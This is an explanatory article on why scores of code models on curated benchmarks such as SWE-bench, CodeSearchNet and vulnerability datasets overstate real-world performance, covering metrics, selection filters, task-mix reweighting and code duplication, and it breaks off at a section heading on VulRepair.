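# Curated benchmarks for code models: why measured accuracy runs high, and how to test whether it transfers

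## Code models, curated benchmarks and what a score claims

A learned code model is a machine-learning model that takes program code as input or produces it as output. The smallest are classifiers with a single job, such as marking functions that contain a security hole. The largest are general language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write, explain and repair software. Researchers and companies compare these models on curated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items that people or scripts have selected, cleaned and labelled. A benchmark score is usually the share of items the model gets right, or a similar measure.

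Someone deciding whether to use a code model wants to know how it will do on their own code and tasks, including half-written functions, and by their own reviewers' standards. External validity is the degree to which a benchmark result holds for that code, those tasks and those standards. Scores often fall when a model moves from the benchmark to unfinished, messy or private code, because of how people build benchmarks and what they assume when they read the scores.

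### A classifier and its four numbers

Suppose a firm wants to run a vulnerability detector over its code. For each function the detector returns one of two verdicts, vulnerable or not. To score it, researchers need functions whose true status somebody has already established. PrimeVul, a dataset built for this purpose, has a balanced test set of 435 vulnerable functions and 435 patched ones, and *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on vulnerability detection, uses it to show how the usual metrics can mislead. Imagine a detector that flags 348 of the vulnerable functions and, wrongly, 174 of the patched ones:

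| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable (435) | 348 true positives | 87 false negatives |
| Patched (435) | 174 false positives | 261 true negatives |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here (348 + 261) / 870, or 70%. Precision is the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, 348 / 522, or 67%. Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags, 348 / 435, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), or 0.73 here. Low precision means the firm's engineers waste time on false alarms, and low recall means it ships vulnerable code.

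F1 is less informative than it looks. On a balanced test set, a detector that flags every function has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.67. That is only six points below the imaginary detector above, even though it raises a false alarm on every patched function. Its accuracy is just 50%, and *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) treats accuracy as the main metric because it reveals this failure. Precision also depends on half the functions in the test set being vulnerable, which is not true of any ordinary codebase.

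A detector of this kind learns from labelled examples, so its makers have to hold some back, usually by splitting the data into three parts. *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network* (2026), for instance, uses 80% of the functions for training, which sets the model's parameters, and 10% for validation, which is used to pick the best of the versions saved during training. The remaining 10% are the test set, which is used only at the end.

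### A coding agent and its hidden tests

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools to read files, edit them, run commands and check the results. A typical job starts with a bug report and ends with a change to a repository, the folders that hold a project's code. Many different changes can fix the same bug, so benchmark designers grade the agent by running tests on the changed program rather than comparing its change with a single correct answer.

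*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that many later benchmarks follow. It draws its tasks from GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects. Users there report a problem as an "issue", and a developer proposes a fix as a "pull request", which the project's maintainers may merge. One task concerns Django, a Python web framework, whose login code queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username. The agent receives the text of the issue and the whole repository as it stood just before the fix, but not the tests or the original human fix, known as the gold patch. In this task, the gold patch adds two lines that return early if the username or password is missing.

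The tests come in two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place, so they check whether the problem is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check that the change broke nothing else. For each submission, a script restores the old code, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's change and runs the tests. If the change does not apply, the script tries once to repair its formatting and gives it a zero if that fails. A task counts as resolved only when every test in both groups passes, and a test missing from the log counts as a failure. The resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved.

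Jimenez and colleagues drew those tasks from 93,139 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. They kept the ones that maintainers had merged, that pointed to an issue, and that changed the project's test files, which left 11,407. Then they ran each candidate once with the new tests alone and once with the human fix added. They dropped a candidate if the software would not install, if no test went from failing to passing, or if the old code crashed on missing names, a sign that the tests relied on a function only the fix had introduced. That left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the original pull requests. The median task has an issue of 140 words, a codebase of nearly 400,000 lines, a fix of about 15 lines inside one function, 51 pass-to-pass tests and exactly one fail-to-pass test, so a single test typically decides whether the bug counts as fixed.

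In 2023 the best model resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset of 500 tasks, and 80.0% on the harder SWE-bench Pro, according to a table R&D World (2026) compiled from the developers' own reports. OpenAI had by then stopped reporting Verified scores, citing faulty tests and models that had seen the solutions during training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

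### Why anyone curates

Both kinds of benchmark are built in roughly the same way. The builders collect raw material, filter it by rules (must parse, must install, must come with tests), clean it, attach an answer key and decide which part is for testing. In a vulnerability dataset the answer key is a label on each function, and in SWE-bench it is a set of tests.

The history of benchmarking explains much of the practice. By the late 1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had spent years funding machine translation and vision research that promised a great deal, and it needed a way to measure progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts that DARPA settled on concrete problems, public training data and a score on data the models had not seen. This made rival systems comparable for the first time. One firm's private, messy code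 doesn't allow such comparisons, because nobody else can run their model on it.

Curation also removes items that no one could get right. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified because some of the original tests rejected correct fixes and some issue descriptions were too vague to act on. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and 500 were kept. Grading must also be repeatable. If the same code passes a test on Linux and fails it on Windows, the result depends on the machine, so curators pin the software environment for each task.

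Each of these filters has a drawback. Jimenez and colleagues chose popular projects because they tend to be better maintained, with clearer contribution rules and better test coverage. This is sensible for grading thousands of submissions automatically, but it leaves out undocumented internal tools with no tests, where a good deal of paid programming happens.

### From a score to a forecast

Reading a test score as a forecast needs an assumption, and statisticians can state it exactly. Write f for the model, (x, y) for a test item and its right answer, and ℓ for the penalty on one item, say 0 for a correct output and 1 for a wrong one. The error measured on n test items is the average penalty:

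R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

People want to know the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the model's average penalty over the population the test items came from. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together let the error measured on the test items stand in for the expected error. The items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them, they must be drawn independently from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them.

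The second condition matters most here, because it limits the forecast to the population that the curators sampled. If next month's work comes from somewhere else, the arithmetic gives no guarantee. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that the identical-distribution requirement is fundamental but neglected, and attributes much of the difficulty of moving models into production to its failure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found random sampling in only 17.1% of them, while 46.2% picked at least some items by rule, as SWE-bench does. SWE-bench tasks are not independent draws either, because 850 of the 2,294 come from Django, so a model that knows Django well has an advantage on more than a third of the benchmark.

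Small changes in how test data is collected can lower a model's score. ImageNet is a benchmark of labelled photographs that drove much of the progress in computer vision. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for it by imitating the original method. Well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures but kept their order. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets of pictures were put together. Vision results do not automatically apply to code, but this one shows buyers that a ranking may hold on new data even when the scores do not.

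Sampling error is a separate and much simpler problem. A pass rate p on n independent tasks has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 74.1% for that model on DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks. The standard error is about 4 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 66% to 82%. The other five models listed score between 67.4% and 73.8%, inside that interval. Every model attempts the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could separate them somewhat better. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Adding tasks reduces sampling error but does not correct the bias from unrepresentative tasks.

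They also don't help if the score measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability it is meant to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared model rankings across 56 benchmarks. Rankings on the accuracy part of BBQ, a test meant to measure social bias, matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings on other bias tests, so that part may be measuring reasoning. Such a score could be perfectly repeatable and hold up on fresh questions, yet still not measure bias.

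SWE-bench might measure bug-fixing in well-kept Python libraries very well, but a bank with thirty years of COBOL would still learn little from it about how well a model would work on its own code. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues more generally that even a well-supported claim about an ability is not enough to carry a benchmark result into practice. A buyer needs evidence that the score reflects the ability and that the ability transfers to the buyer's own work.

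### Nine benchmarks behind three launches

*Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examines how well current coding benchmarks manage the first step, naming an ability and measuring it. The team listed every coding benchmark in the reports that accompanied GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, the newest frontier models in October 2026. Of the nine benchmarks they found, only DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench appeared in all three reports, and SWE-bench Verified was no longer on the list. One team member, with help from a language model, then read the publication that introduced each benchmark and noted which ability its makers set out to measure and which metrics they reported.

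| Benchmark | Tasks | Ability | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 113, written from scratch | Software engineering (stated) | Pass rate |
| FrontierCode | 150, written by project maintainers | Coding (inferred) | Pass rate; weighted rubric score |
| SWE-Atlas | 284 code questions, test-writing and refactoring tasks | Software engineering (inferred) | Pass rate; rubric-set pass rate |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 GitHub issues in nine languages | Software engineering (stated) | Pass rate |
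| SWE-bench Multimodal | 619, from JavaScript libraries | Bug fixing (inferred) | Pass rate |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865, from 41 repositories | Software development (inferred) | Pass rate |
| Terminal-Bench | 66 command-line tasks | Command-line use (inferred) | Pass rate |
| Vibe Code Bench | 100 web applications to build | Web development (inferred) | Workflow accuracy |
| FrontierSWE | 34 | Too little information | Not assessed |

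Berndt and colleagues found that six of the eight benchmarks they could assess did not explicitly state the ability being tested, so they had to infer it from the tasks. Seven of the eight report a pass rate, and for five of those it is the only metric. Labels as broad as "software engineering" therefore rest, in most cases, on whether a change passed its checks. Passing is decent evidence that a model can implement a change someone else has described, but much weaker evidence that it can work out what a customer wants, design a system, review a colleague's code or maintain a codebase for years.

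FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas also use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model judges where no program can. FrontierCode's rubrics cover things like test quality and whether the change stays within its scope, and failing one blocking criterion brings the score to zero. According to Berndt and colleagues, it is still an open question whether those rubric scores track the code quality that maintainers care about.

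Their study is short and preliminary, and the inferred labels are one team's reading. They did not audit how the benchmark makers had validated their tasks, and they explicitly do not call any of the nine invalid. Counting metrics is also crude, as they acknowledge, because a single pass rate over varied, well-chosen tasks could cover an ability better than five metrics over narrow ones. The count does show that the breadth of the label needs other support, which the benchmark publications mostly leave the reader to supply.

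Launch announcements widen the gap. In the GPT-6 Astra post, OpenAI calls the model "the best model for software engineering to date". Its own table has Astra ahead on Terminal-Bench (57.9%, against 55.8% for the next model) and narrowly ahead on DeepSWE. The earlier Claude Fable 5 is slightly ahead on both FrontierCode scores, 64.9% to 64.5% and 53.5% to 53.3%. The post also quotes customers who saw improvements on private tests, so the table isn't its only evidence. Still, the claim covers a field of work, while the table contains a handful of pass rates and rubric scores that rank the models differently.

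To narrow such a claim to their own situation, readers need to know what kinds of task a model passed and failed. Berndt and colleagues checked seven of the benchmarks for this information. Six give each task's repository, four its programming language, and two its difficulty.

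## Comparing the benchmark with the code and requests the model will meet

Before buyers can apply a score to their own situation, they have to describe the target population, meaning the code and tasks where the score is supposed to predict performance. They should write this description before anyone runs a test, because a team that has already seen a good score will be tempted to describe its work in terms that fit the benchmark.

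The table below has seven entries for such a description. The middle column describes SWE-bench Verified. Its task mix comes from *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), and the average code and issue lengths are those Jimenez and colleagues give for the full SWE-bench. The right-hand column describes an invented claims team at an insurance company. Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does.

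| | SWE-bench Verified | Claims team (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of code | A change to one repository | A change across several services |
| Languages | Python | Java, SQL, some COBOL |
| Size | About 438,000 lines per repository | 2 million lines in 60 repositories |
| Is the code finished? | Yes, it installs and its tests run | Often mid-change, sometimes broken |
| How requests arrive | A GitHub issue of about 195 words | A chat message of a sentence or two |
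| Task mix | 87% bug fixes, 9% features, 4% refactoring | 9% small bug fixes, 27% features, 24% refactoring, 40% explaining, planning and reviewing |
| Who accepts the result | Hidden tests | Two reviewers and a release manager |

Memory is a poor source for the right-hand column. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, suggest taking completed changes from the repositories where the agent will work and keeping the request, the original code and the accepted change for each. They recommend listing missing written requests or tests as gaps, because dropping those changes could make the evaluation easier than the work. For chat assistants, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, would also record who the users are, which product they use and when the sample dates from, because habits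 change as products and models change.

### How a filter moves a score

The curators' rules for admitting items to a benchmark are its selection filters. Suppose a filter keeps a share s of the population, and the model scores A_kept on those items and A_dropped on the others. Its score on the whole population is

A_all = s · A_kept + (1 − s) · A_dropped

so the benchmark overstates it by

A_kept − A_all = (1 − s) · (A_kept − A_dropped)

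If a filter keeps 40% of items, and the model scores 80% on those and 50% on the rest, its accuracy on all items is 62%, so the benchmark score is 18 points too high. If the model does equally well on the kept and dropped items, the filter does not bias the score, however many items it drops. A filter that drops easy items makes the score too low.

Curators often drop items because they have no answer key for them, which leaves A_dropped unknown. *RealSWE* (2026), a benchmark of realistic user requests, is an exception. Its filters kept 381 of 1,229 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, but the 848 rejected tasks still had tests, so the researchers could run the same model on both groups. The kept tasks were no easier, no smaller and no more concentrated in a few repositories than the rejected ones.

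### CodeSearchNet: functions that come with documentation

In *CodeSearchNet Challenge*, Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019) built a widely used corpus for code search, where a programmer describes a function in words and the system finds it. They needed millions of descriptions paired with functions, so they used the first paragraph of each function's documentation as a stand-in for a search query. They collected the functions from public GitHub projects that at least one other project used and whose licences allowed copying. Of the 6,452,446 functions, 36% had documentation. The share was 73% in PHP and under 9% in JavaScript.

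*CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a collection of datasets for ten code-related tasks, reused the corpus and filtered it again. About a million pairs remained for code summarisation, roughly 16% of the original functions. For JavaScript, 3.5% remained.

| Filter | What it removes | How common that is in ordinary work | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has documentation | Undocumented functions | 64% of functions even in this corpus | Up |
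| At least three lines of code | Stubs and one-line accessors | Routine in most codebases | Down, since these are easy to describe |
| Not a test, constructor or standard method | Test and set-up code | Present in nearly every project | Unclear |
| Not a near copy of another function | Pasted and generated code | Common | Down |
| Code parses | Half-typed functions, broken snippets | Constant in an editor, rare in saved versions | Up for help while typing, little for searching finished code |
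| Documentation has 3 to 256 tokens, in English, without links | Terse, very long, cluttered or foreign-language comments | Normal in many firms | Up |

The last column is mostly inference from how the tasks work, but there is some evidence for the documentation filter. Husain and colleagues point out that the person who writes a function usually writes its documentation too, at about the same time and in the same words. A model can therefore find the right function by matching vocabulary. Lu and colleagues measured how much this helps by replacing function and variable names in the Python data with placeholders such as "func" and "arg0". Mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the right answer in each list of results, fell from 0.809 to 0.419 for RoBERTa and from 0.869 to 0.507 for CodeBERT. Real code has names, so these drops overstate what a searcher would experience,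 but they show how much the models relied on names.

Husain and colleagues also tried 99 search queries, most of them adapted from common Bing searches, and had programmers judge the results. On the documentation test, a neural model using self-attention had come first of five, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.70, and a much simpler model that ignores word order had come fourth, with 0.62. On the search queries the simple model came first, scoring 0.34 against 0.24 for the self-attention model on a measure that rewards putting relevant results near the top. The ImageNet models kept their order on new pictures, but here a buyer who trusted the curated ranking would have picked the wrong model. The evidence is weak in some respects because there were only 99 queries, the judged results came from the same family of models, and the judges agreed only moderately.

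Selection can also make a test harder than ordinary use. Lu and colleagues built a second test from real web searches, in which 13 developers marked whether a given function answered a given query. They marked 642 pairs "no" and 422 "yes", so always answering "no" would have been right 60% of the time. CodeBERT scored 47.8%, partly because the researchers had used a similar CodeBERT model to choose the two closest functions for each query, so the test contained many functions that almost answered the query.

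### SWE-bench: from pull requests to 500 tasks

SWE-bench's first selection rules kept only merged pull requests that were linked to an issue and edited tests, which excluded 88% of those collected. These rules fit some projects' habits better than others. Django and the plotting library matplotlib each supplied 18% of the pull requests, but Django supplied 37% of the tasks and matplotlib only 8%.

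*RealSWE* measures how concentrated tasks are in a few repositories with an effective number of repositories, N = 1 / Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is each repository's share. N is the number of equally sized repositories that would give the same concentration. In the counts that Jimenez and colleagues published, N falls from 7.8 for the pull requests to 5.1 for the finished tasks, although both include all 12 projects. Brand and Denain report that nearly half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django. That probably raises scores, because models have seen so much Django code in training.

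Requiring a linked issue excludes work that starts without a written problem report. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) collected 32,079 tasks with linked issues from 3,617 repositories. Without the requirement, it released more than 120,000 further tasks, with problem descriptions written by a language model. The two sets went through different later checks, so their sizes are only roughly comparable, but merged and tested changes without an issue are clearly common. Excluding these changes probably raises the score, since a written issue gives the agent something definite to work from. Brand and Denain add that requiring a merged change with edited tests heavily favours small, isolated bugs.

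About one in five of the remaining candidates were left after the trial runs, and all of those have software that installs. Developers often deal with broken builds, but the agent starts with a working one, which probably also raises the score. Dropping tests that relied on a name only the fix introduced raises the score too, but that increase is justified, because no reviewer would reject a good fix for using a different name.

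Human review then produced SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers per task. A task was removed if any of its reviewers raised a serious objection. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct fix, and 68.3% were removed in all. From the remaining tasks, OpenAI kept as many of those estimated to take over an hour as it could and sampled the rest at random to reach 500. GPT-4o, with the same agent software, resolved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the new one. Putting these figures into the formula above gives a resolve rate of about 8% on the removed tasks.

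Some of that rise corrects an unfair score. One removed task, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, reported that a setting had no effect, but its hidden test required a warning with exact wording that the developers had settled in a discussion the agent couldn't see. Tasks with vague descriptions are different, because people write vague requests every day and a colleague would ask what they meant. OpenAI notes that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so an easier mix of tasks can't be the whole explanation. But removing vague tasks would raise scores at every difficulty level, just as removing impossible ones would. OpenAI released the reviewers' annotations, so a team that often gets vague requests can score a model separately on the tasks flagged only for vagueness.

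The mix of tasks also got easier. Reviewers estimated that about 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer over an hour, compared with fewer than 10% of those in Verified.

### Benchmarks with the same label

Choosing another benchmark with the right label doesn't solve the problem. Shayanfar and colleagues took 2,487 Python tasks from five benchmarks and ran six agent configurations on each, 14,922 runs in all. Three configurations used Claude models and three used Alibaba's Qwen models. The team described every task by its gold patch, along three lines:

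- **Spread** is the share of the repository's directories that the change reaches.
- **Novelty** is the number of lines added divided by the number added and deleted, so a patch that adds 30 lines and deletes 10 scores 0.75.
- **Centrality** combines how many modules depend on the changed code, how many it depends on, how often recent commits touched the same files, and how large and complex the changed functions are.

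Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite differed on all three, although both consist mainly of bug fixes.

How the benchmarks are built explains much of this. Three of them test "feature implementation". FEA-Bench uses pull requests that add new functions or classes, and gives the agent their names, inputs and descriptions. FeatBench allows changes only inside existing functions and doesn't give the agent those details. FeatureBench deletes at least 100 lines from a working program and has the agent restore the missing behaviour, so its novelty scores are close to 1 for any feature. FEA-Bench tasks are more like the requests of a team whose engineers design the interface before handing over the coding, while FeatBench tasks are more like those of a team that passes on a customer's wish.

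In all six configurations, successful runs involved less spread and less centrality than failed runs. The associations are modest, between 0.14 and 0.35 on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means perfect. They also pool benchmarks that differ in other ways, and FEA-Bench supplies more than half the tasks. They suggest that a benchmark full of contained changes will overstate how well an agent will do on shared, heavily used code, but a buyer can't use them to work out how many points to subtract.

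Pass rates also don't measure patch size, which affects how much reviewers would have to read. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest configuration in the study, resolved 1,083 of the tasks. Its patches tended to be larger than the human ones on FeatBench and smaller on FeatureBench, where comments and documentation make up a third of the reference lines.

### What developers ask for

Benchmark tasks also differ from the requests engineers make in ordinary work. Slinko and colleagues at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, studied 4,782 sessions in which engineers used a coding agent inside the company's editors. They used a language model to sort about 14,000 user messages into 16 types. Bug fixes (25.9%) and new features (18.9%) together made up under half of the messages, but they make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Other messages asked the agent to do things like explain code, plan,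 review or run commands.

The labels are approximate. Three models labelled 100 of the sessions and agreed on 76.1% of them on average, and the researchers had no human-labelled set to check against. That is a large error for the rarer types, but it could hardly account for the gap between 45% and 94%.

The same method gave a different mix of requests for each of three public collections of coding sessions. One was dominated by running commands, and another by running commands and planning. The third came closest to the JetBrains data but had more planning. Slinko and colleagues conclude that no single distribution of requests is realistic for everyone, and that a benchmark should name the users it represents. Their own data cover people who chose a particular agent in one company's editors, so the claims team couldn't use the JetBrains mix either.

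They then tested whether spreading a request over several messages changes the result. Half of the sessions had only one user message, but a third had at least three, whereas SWE-bench Pro puts everything in one message. The team split the descriptions of 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks into three messages each, keeping every requirement, and ran four models three times on both versions. Splitting roughly doubled the cost. Resolve rates rose for some models and fell for others, mostly by no more than they varied between repeated runs.

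A buyer could take this as mild reassurance about success rates and a warning about budgets. The experiment doesn't test vague requests, because the three messages together contained everything in the original. It also doesn't test back-and-forth, because the researchers fixed the messages in advance. Other experiments measure the effect of realistic wording.

### Reweighting a score by task mix

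If the benchmark reports results by task type, a buyer can correct for a different mix with simple arithmetic. Write aₖ for the model's score on task type k and wₖ for that type's share of the target population. The reweighted score is

A_target = Σ wₖ · aₖ

This example for the claims team is invented, including its benchmark of 500 tasks. Only 60% of the team's requests are for kinds of coding work the benchmark contains, so the last column gives shares of that 60%.

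| Task type | Tasks | Model's score | Share of benchmark | Share of team's coding requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bug fixes | 350 | 80% | 70% | 15% |
| New features | 100 | 50% | 20% | 45% |
| Refactoring | 50 | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| **Weighted score** | | | **70%** | **50.5%** |

The model's accuracy on each type of request is the same in both columns. Its overall accuracy drops from 70% to about 50% only because a smaller share of the team's requests are of the types the model handles well.

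The new figure also has a larger standard error, 3.6 percentage points instead of 2.0, because 40% of the weight now comes from 50 refactoring tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, that 40% would come from about 20 tasks.

Reweighting assumes that the model does as well on the team's bug fixes as on the benchmark's, and the profiles by Shayanfar and colleagues give good reason to doubt that. Splitting the task types more finely helps, for example by separating single-file fixes from fixes across several files. But each group then contains fewer tasks, and many benchmarks don't publish the details needed to form the groups.

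Weighting can't supply a score for the explaining, planning and reviewing tasks that make up the other 40% of the claims team's requests, because the benchmark has none. The model's overall success rate would be about 30% if it failed all of those requests and about 70% if it handled all of them, a range that includes the original headline score.

Slinko and colleagues recommend listing such types as uncovered instead of filling the gap with tasks that nobody can check. They added one missing type, questions about how a project's code works, by generating questions with hidden reference answers. The four models answered between 69.8% and 83.0% of them correctly, as judged by another language model. Slinko and colleagues describe automatic checking of plans and code reviews as an open problem, so for those a team needs either human judges or tasks drawn from its own records.

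Rare but dangerous requests have little effect on a weighted score. If one message in a thousand has the agent delete a database table, that type of request gets a weight of 0.001, so a model that always gets it wrong loses only a tenth of a percentage point. Slinko and colleagues advise choosing such cases before any weighting and reporting their results separately.

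## Checking for duplicated code and memorised answers

Reweighting a score to fit a buyer's own mix of tasks helps only if the model had not already trained on the test code or the answers. Such training often happens by accident because public code contains many copies.

### Where the copies come from

Programmers often reuse whole files. *DéjàVu* (Lopes, Maj and colleagues, 2017) examined about 428 million Java, C++, Python and JavaScript files from 4.5 million GitHub projects. It excluded forks, the linked copies GitHub makes when someone wants to develop a project separately, and still found only 85 million distinct files. The other 80% were extra copies, though the paper's abstract gives the figure as 70%. The share of extra copies ranged from 40% in Java to 94% in JavaScript.

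Most of the JavaScript copies come from developers saving installed libraries alongside their own code. The installation tool, npm, puts these libraries in a folder named node_modules. Only 6% of projects included that folder, but they supplied almost 70% of the files. In other languages, developers paste in popular libraries, and frameworks such as Django generate the same starter files for every new project. Even without JavaScript, 58% of the files were extra copies.

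Choosing well-known projects can still leave a large share of duplicated code. *Analyzing Large Code Repositories* (Máj, 2023), a thesis that reprints the study, gives the share of copies among the most-starred projects as 44% in JavaScript, 41% in C++, 28% in Python and 9% in Java.

### How copies change a score

In *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, Allamanis (2018) explains that the effect of duplicated code on a model depends on where the copies fall when researchers split their data. In-train duplicates are all in the training set and push the model to fit one file more closely than the rest. In-test duplicates are all in the test set, so one file counts several times towards the score. Cross-set duplicates have copies in both sets, so the test includes code the model trained on.

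The effect of counting a file several times has an exact formula. Suppose a test set D has |D| files, of which |X| are distinct, and file xᵢ appears cᵢ times. Write f(xᵢ) for the model's score on that file, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The measured score counts every copy:

f̂ = (1/|D|) · Σ cᵢ · f(xᵢ)

Each cᵢ is one original plus cᵢ − 1 extra copies. Separating the originals from the extras gives

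f̂ = (1 − d) · f̄ + d · β

with

- d = (|D| − |X|) / |D|, the share of files that are extra copies
- f̄ = (1/|X|) · Σ f(xᵢ), the score when each distinct file counts once
- β = (1/(|D| − |X|)) · Σ (cᵢ − 1) · f(xᵢ), the average score over the extra copies

The divisor in β has to be the number of extra copies. Dividing by |X|, the number of distinct files, is an easy mistake, and the two parts then don't add up to the measured score. For example, if a model is tested on 1,000 files, 800 of them distinct, and gets 50% of the distinct files and 180 of the 200 extra copies right, its measured score is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%, or 58%. With the wrong divisor, β would be 180/800, or 22.5%, and the total would be 44.5%.

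In Allamanis's experiments, in-test duplicates hardly changed the score because the repeated files were not especially easy or hard. Cross-set duplicates do more harm. The model has trained on those files, which raises f(xᵢ) itself, so the score stays too high even when each file counts once in the formula.

Random splitting produces many of them. Suppose a builder assigns each file to training with probability k, independently of the others. A group of v copies falls entirely into training with probability k^v and entirely into the test set with probability (1 − k)^v. In all other cases it straddles the split:

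P(straddle) = 1 − k^v − (1 − k)^v

If 60% of files are randomly assigned to training, two copies of a file have a 48% chance (1 − 0.36 − 0.16) of ending up with one in training and one outside it. The chance that at least one copy falls on each side is 72% for a group of three and 91% for a group of five.

### Finding near copies

A program can find exact copies by comparing files byte for byte, but a changed comment or version number defeats it. Allamanis therefore compared the words in each file. The detector keeps only identifiers (the names of variables, functions and so on) and literal values such as numbers and strings. It stores them in two ways, as a set, which records each word once, and as a multiset, which also records how often the word occurs. It then compares files by Jaccard similarity, which is the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union:

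J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two files with 50 distinct words each, 46 of them shared, have 54 distinct words between them, so their similarity is 46/54, or about 0.85. The detector treats two files as duplicates if their similarity is above 0.8 for the sets and above 0.7 for the multisets. It skips files with fewer than 20 identifiers. To save time, it assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, all three belong in one group, which is not always true.

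Allamanis inspected 200 of the detected pairs by hand and found that all of them were real duplicates, so the detector raises few false alarms. This check didn't measure how many copies the detector misses. Because it compares files largely by the names in them, it would probably miss a pasted file in which most of the variables had been renamed.

The detector found that between 4.7% and 68.7% of the items in ten published datasets were extra copies, even though the builders had already removed exact copies. In Java-Large, a dataset of 1.9 million files, a random 60:40 split would leave 24.1% of the test files with a near copy in the training set. The builders' own split kept each project wholly on one side, which cut the figure to 8.9%. Splitting by project is therefore an easy improvement, but some copies cross project boundaries. Splitting by date doesn't remove the need to check for duplicates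 either, because developers paste old code into new files.

### What the copies were worth

To isolate the effect, Allamanis trained each model with the copies left in, as earlier researchers had done, and then scored it on two versions of the test set, one that included files with copies in the training data and one that excluded them.

| Task | Model | Copies in test set | Copies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
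| Predict the next token, all tokens | Simple neural network | 55.1% | 49.1% |
| Predict the next token, identifiers only | Simple neural network | 17.7% | 8.6% |
| Predict string literals | PHOG, a non-neural completion model | 43.9% | 25.6% |
| Recover variable names | JsNice, a non-neural tool for JavaScript | 55.0% | 34.4% |
| Name a function from its body (F1) | code2vec, a neural network | 51.0% | 44.7% |

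The first four rows use JavaScript-150k, where a random 60:40 split leaves about 24% of test files with a copy in training. If that share holds here and all files are about the same length, the simple network must have predicted about 74% of the tokens in copied files, against 49% elsewhere. For identifiers the figures are roughly 46% and 9%. Names are affected most because they are rare and hard to guess without having seen the file. Keywords and punctuation are predictable either way, so a buyer who looks only at accuracy over all tokens will see a small drop once copies are removed, even though accuracy on identifiers, the useful part of the completion, has halved.

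Duplicates can also distort how models rank. When Allamanis made the simple network larger, its gain from duplicates grew, presumably because it used the extra capacity to memorise them. A large model could therefore beat a small one on a contaminated test without being better on new code. Allamanis recommends including a baseline that only memorises, such as one that looks up the most similar training example. If that baseline does suspiciously well, the test set probably contains duplicates of training examples.

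Removing copies from the training data as well usually helped a little. Code2vec's F1 rose from 44.7% to 46.0%. JsNice was the exception, falling from 34.4% to 29.4%, perhaps because it had less data to learn from.

### When copies belong in the test

Whether to remove duplicates from a test depends on how the model will be used. A developer who wants a file that already exists will paste it, so a completion tool rarely has to produce one token by token, and a completion test should leave copies out. JsNice, however, recovers readable names in existing code, and its makers told Allamanis that people often submit code bundled with various versions of common libraries. Recognising those libraries helps these users, so a test without copies would understate how well the tool works for them.

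The insurance claims team from the previous section would face the same question if many of its repositories contained a pasted copy of one date-handling library. The copies belong in the team's test if it wants the model to edit them, but not if nobody is allowed to change them.

There is also a middle way, which is to keep all copies but give each file a weight of 1/cᵢ:

f̄ = (1/|X|) · Σ f(xᵢ)/cᵢ, summed over all files in D

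If each file is weighted by one divided by the number of copies in its group, a group of five copies counts as much as a single unique file. Researchers can use the same weights during training, where small variations between near copies may teach the model something. They still have to remove duplicates that appear in both the training and test sets from one of the two, because weighting doesn't fix that overlap.

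### VulRepair: from 44% to 9% or 13%

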